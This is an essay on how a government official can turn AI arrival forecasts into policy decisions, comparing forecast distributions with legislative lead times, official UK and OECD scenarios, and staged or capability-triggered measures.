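Suppose an official receives a memo in December 2026 saying that AI will, "conservatively", match top experts by 2046. The official could work through it in six steps.

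1. Write down the event, the vintage and the sense of "conservative". The memo's author explains that she means top-expert-dominating AI, that she made the forecast this month, and that she used the word because her date is later than most.
2. Get probabilities for fixed years. The author says that 2046 is her median and that she gives a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2032.
3. Compare the forecast with a dated reference point for a similar event. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the memo is very late by comparison. It is slightly early compared with the expert panel that gave a median of 2050 for AGI that spring.
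4. Count the independent sources. If the memo cites three reports that rely on the same data, they count for little more than one.
5. Match the probabilities to the policy's lead time, which is how long the measure takes to have an effect after someone decides on it.
6. Set conditions for review, by writing down which results would change the decision and when to look for them.

Many authors publish only a median, so the official may have to email them to complete the second step. With a median and a 10th percentile, the official can estimate the rest of the distribution. If it is lognormal, the official can find the standard deviation of the logarithm by dividing the median wait by the 10th-percentile wait, taking the natural logarithm of the result, and dividing that by 1.28. The memo's author forecasts a median wait of 20 years and a 10th-percentile wait of about 5.6 years, which gives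 a standard deviation of 1. The same method gives about 1.1 for Eli Lifland's forecast for an automated coder, made at the end of 2025, so 1 is not unusually wide.

The table compares the memo with a forecast that has the same spread and a median ten years earlier.

| Chance of arrival by the end of | Median 2036 | Median 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| 2031 | 24.4% | 8.3% |
| 2036 | 50% | 24.4% |
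| 2046 | 75.6% | 50% |

### When a ten-year disagreement changes the decision

Suppose the official can start a measure now or in two years, and it takes three years to have an effect. If the event arrives within three years, the measure comes too late either way. If it arrives more than five years from now, the measure is ready either way. The delay matters only if the event arrives between three and five years from now, that is, between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

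By subtraction, the forecast with the 2036 median puts that chance at about 13%, and the memo puts it at 5.4%. The official should start now if

chance that the delay matters × loss avoided > extra cost of starting now

Suppose starting now costs an extra $10 million. If the measure would avoid a loss of $100 million, starting now is worthwhile when the chance is above 10%. Only the 13% forecast supports starting now in that case, because the other is 5.4%. If the measure would avoid a loss of $200 million, the threshold falls to 5%, and both forecasts support starting now.

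In the second case, the memo's result is close and depends on how uncertain its author is. If she kept her median but was more confident in it, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the chance would fall to 3.3% and the official should wait. If she was less confident, with a standard deviation of 1.5, it would rise to 7.5%. An official who asks only for the median can't tell how confident she is.

A very early forecast can also be a reason not to start a slow measure.

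| Median wait | Chance that the delay matters | If the loss is 10 times the cost | If the loss is 20 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | Wait | Start now |
| 2 years | 16% | Start now | Start now |
| 5 years | 20% | Start now | Start now |
| 10 years | 13% | Start now | Start now |
| 20 years | 5.4% | Wait | Start now |
| 40 years | 1.4% | Wait | Wait |

Someone with a median forecast of one year and someone with a median forecast of 20 years would both reject this measure when the loss is ten times the cost. The first person thinks there is an 86% chance the event will come before the measure is ready, and should look for something that works within months. The second person thinks there will probably be time to adopt it later.

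The calculation assumes that the measure prevents the whole loss if it is ready in time and none of it otherwise. If the measure would prevent only half, the official should halve the loss avoided. That would turn a 20-to-1 case into a 10-to-1 case, and the forecasts would again lead to different decisions.

### How long real measures take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine those providers in August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force and about five and a quarter years after the proposal.

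*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
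- The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

For each of these lead times, the table gives the chance that the event happens before the measure takes effect. It again uses a standard deviation of 1.

| Lead time | Median 2 years away | Median 10 years away | Median 20 years away |
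|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, if it became law today: 1.5 years | 39% | 3% | 0.5% |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force to fines: 2 years | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to fines: 5.25 years | 83% | 26% | 9% |

The time a legislature needs can matter more than the start date written into the bill. If the forecast's median is 10 years, the risk that the law comes too late is about five times as high over the EU's whole process as over only the part after the Act entered into force. An official deciding whether to propose a law should use the longer period.

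Governments can move much faster when they don't need a new law. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House group, the SI Force, had given leading AI developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. That was less than four weeks after their article appeared. Hiring an auditor is only the start of an audit, but someone whose median forecast is one or two years would still get more from a measure like this than from a five-year legislative process.

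Lead times could be even longer if governments wait for a disaster before they begin. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, reports that more than 70% of the foreign policy experts surveyed thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. The survey covered what the world would look like in 2035, including who would be able to build the most advanced AI, so it gives no arrival date to compare with a forecast. Its respondents' expertise is also more relevant to how quickly governments act than to how quickly AI improves.

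A law can also change when the forecast event happens. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it doesn't estimate when AI would arrive if Congress passed the bill and the regulator used that power.

### Official scenarios and their slowest case

Governments and international bodies mostly avoid giving dates. They publish scenarios, which describe several possible futures without assigning a probability to any of them.

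The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios. Progress slows in two, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one. The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which reviews the scientific evidence for governments, also presents four scenarios for 2030, based on the OECD's analysis, according to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's page *International AI safety report 2026*.

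The slowest scenario in a set may only describe the slowest progress its writers considered plausible at the time, so it is not necessarily a cautious forecast. The first set of UK scenarios, which the office developed in 2023, included a future called "AI Disappoints". The closest equivalent in the 2026 set is "Slow Burn", which the office says it changed to reflect more clearly that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. An official who chose the slowest UK scenario in both years would have planned for much more capable AI the second time, without deciding to be less cautious.

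The OECD's slowest scenario went out of date even faster. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate each scenario with the length of software task that AI could complete half the time in mid-2030, which they put at 4 hours if progress stalled. They published the paper in February 2026. That same month, METR measured a model at about 12 hours, and even the low end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours. The paper's evidence ended in October 2025, so the forecast was already four months old when it was published. Progress could still stall, but now at a higher level than the paper describes.

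The OECD paper's 2030 figure for slower progress was two days, which means about 48 hours of work because the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes and so uses 24-hour days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that by November 2026 public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate models would reach 48 hours in three months. At the seven-month doubling time the OECD paper started from, they would take six. METR has moved to newer and harder tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but on this measure AI will probably reach the OECD's "slow" level for 2030 by mid-2027.

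The fastest scenario may not be extreme enough either. In the UK's "Take-Off" scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onward. Lifland and colleagues think there is roughly an even chance of that happening before 2028. A department that tested a policy against all five UK scenarios would still not have tested it against AI reaching that level so early.

You can't tell how likely fast or slow progress is from the number of scenarios that show it. For the first UK set, the office combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible futures. It removed the incoherent ones until 13 were left, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as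 fast, which have 512 possible sets of answers. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such a future "is unlikely". Choosing scenarios this way is sensible for planning, but it means that an official can't give each of five scenarios a 20% chance.

The OECD paper comes closest to stating what its experts expected. In interviews for the paper, nine experts gave expectations for 2030 that matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues. Some also thought acceleration was plausible, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

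Agreement among the three official documents adds little evidence, because some of the same people worked on more than one of them. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was one of the nine experts. That report's writing team also contributed to the OECD paper. Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, is among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the UK scenarios.

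Scenarios are much more useful for finding out how a policy could fail. The Government Office for Science suggests testing a policy against each future, noting where it stops working, and looking for actions that help in several of them. The UK's health department adapted the scenarios in this way, but it assumed AI would become highly capable and kept only the three futures in which progress continues or accelerates. It reasoned that the important question was how the UK would deploy, govern and capture value from advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. The department can use the exercise to find where hospitals would struggle if AI advances quickly, but not to estimate how much money it would waste by preparing for AI that arrives late.

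### The case against acting on an early date

Acting early takes money and attention that a government could use elsewhere. The people in Toner's account who called early preparation a waste of time had existing problems to work on, and those problems remain when a forecast moves earlier. The "extra cost" in the calculation above should therefore include the work the same staff would otherwise have done.

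Some early actions are also hard to undo. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A health service that followed this advice could not have replaced the missing doctors quickly, because training takes years.

Rules written early may also fit the technology badly. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act came more than a year before ChatGPT and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but that threshold can go out of date. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for three years, developers could match a model at the threshold with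 about one twenty-third of the computation, which would put the new model far below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but this helps only if the Commission keeps it up to date.

Governments can also lose credibility. In the worked example, an official who acts on a 13% chance has an 87% chance of finding that starting two years later would have been just as good. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf over a single ozone warning, and an AI ministry could face the same accusation. Publishing the probability along with the decision would help, since a 13% forecast isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. But many people will remember only that the government warned them and nothing happened.

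Finally, the evidence for early dates may be misleading. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate. The delay would be longer if AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, as Naam found at OpenAI between June and October 2026. This is a good reason to add a year or two, and possibly several, to a forecast based on benchmarks, but it doesn't by itself support a delay of decades. The internal data may also understate what AI can do if staff rarely give it very long tasks.

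### Limiting the cost of being wrong

An official can often avoid choosing between acting now and waiting by dividing a measure into stages. Suppose drafting rules and hiring staff take two of the three years in the earlier example and account for $1 million of the $10 million extra cost. The official could start that work now, decide in two years whether to spend the remaining $9 million, and still have the measure ready three years from now.

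This can make early action worthwhile even for someone who accepts the memo's 2046 median and expects the measure to prevent a $100 million loss. Starting the whole measure now would cost an extra $10 million and avoid an expected loss of $5.4 million (5.4% of $100 million). Suppose the evidence in two years has a 10% chance of being alarming enough to go ahead, and that such a warning would come before half of the cases in which the delay matters.

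| Choice | Expected extra cost | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Start everything now | $10 million | $5.4 million |
| Prepare now, decide in two years | $1.9 million | $2.7 million |

Preparing covers only half of the dangerous cases, but it costs less than a fifth as much. It isn't worthwhile if warnings are rare or if preparing doesn't shorten the expensive stage. An official should therefore check that the preparation removes the slowest step, which in the EU's case was passing the law.

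The official could also tie the expensive stage to a measured capability instead of a date. This avoids relying on anyone's median forecast, but the trigger has to allow for the lead time. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 32-fold during the 18 months that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would need. A government that wanted those measures in place before AI could do a month of software work would have to start when AI could do only five hours of it.

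| Level to be ready for | Trigger if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (160 hours) | 5 hours | 27 hours |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 63 hours | 336 hours |

Public models were at 27 hours in November 2026, so AI had already reached both triggers in the first row. At METR's latest rate, it would reach the 63-hour trigger about four months later.

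Measurement error is a reason to lower that trigger. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths 2.3 times too long or too short. To guard against underestimating AI, the official should divide the trigger by 2.3, which lowers it from 63 hours to 27. AI would have reached that trigger as well.

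Naam's comparison suggests that a benchmark trigger could go off much too early for a policy about ordinary work. A government could use benchmarks to trigger cheap steps, such as hiring evaluators, and wait for results from real workplaces before taking expensive ones. Kinniment and colleagues also warn in their title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure". If models become too capable for a test, its scores stop rising and may no longer show progress. A trigger therefore needs a backup, such as a date after which the government reviews the policy even if nobody has reported that the threshold was crossed.

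Some measures are worth taking regardless of when very capable AI arrives. AI-enabled cyberattacks are common even in Slow Burn, and in the other slow UK scenario attackers generally outpace defenders, so fixing flaws in hospital and power-grid software would be useful even without a take-off. A public body that can test AI systems could check current products for bias and later ones for more dangerous abilities, which might satisfy both sides of the debate that Toner describes. These measures should usually come first because they don't depend on settling the forecast. But they don't replace measures that make sense only if very capable AI is close, such as emergency powers to halt training. The official still needs probabilities to decide on those.

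Whatever the official decides, they should review the decision well before the lead time runs out. The AI Futures Project changed its published dates four times between December 2025 and November 2026, so a yearly review could rely on forecasts that the forecasters had already abandoned. For the measure in the example, the official could write down conditions for starting or postponing it in advance, then check them every three months. For example, they might start if a second outside team, working at a different company, confirms that AI is speeding up AI research as much as METR estimated at Anthropic. They might postpone if the length of tasks AI completes in real workplaces fails to double within a year.
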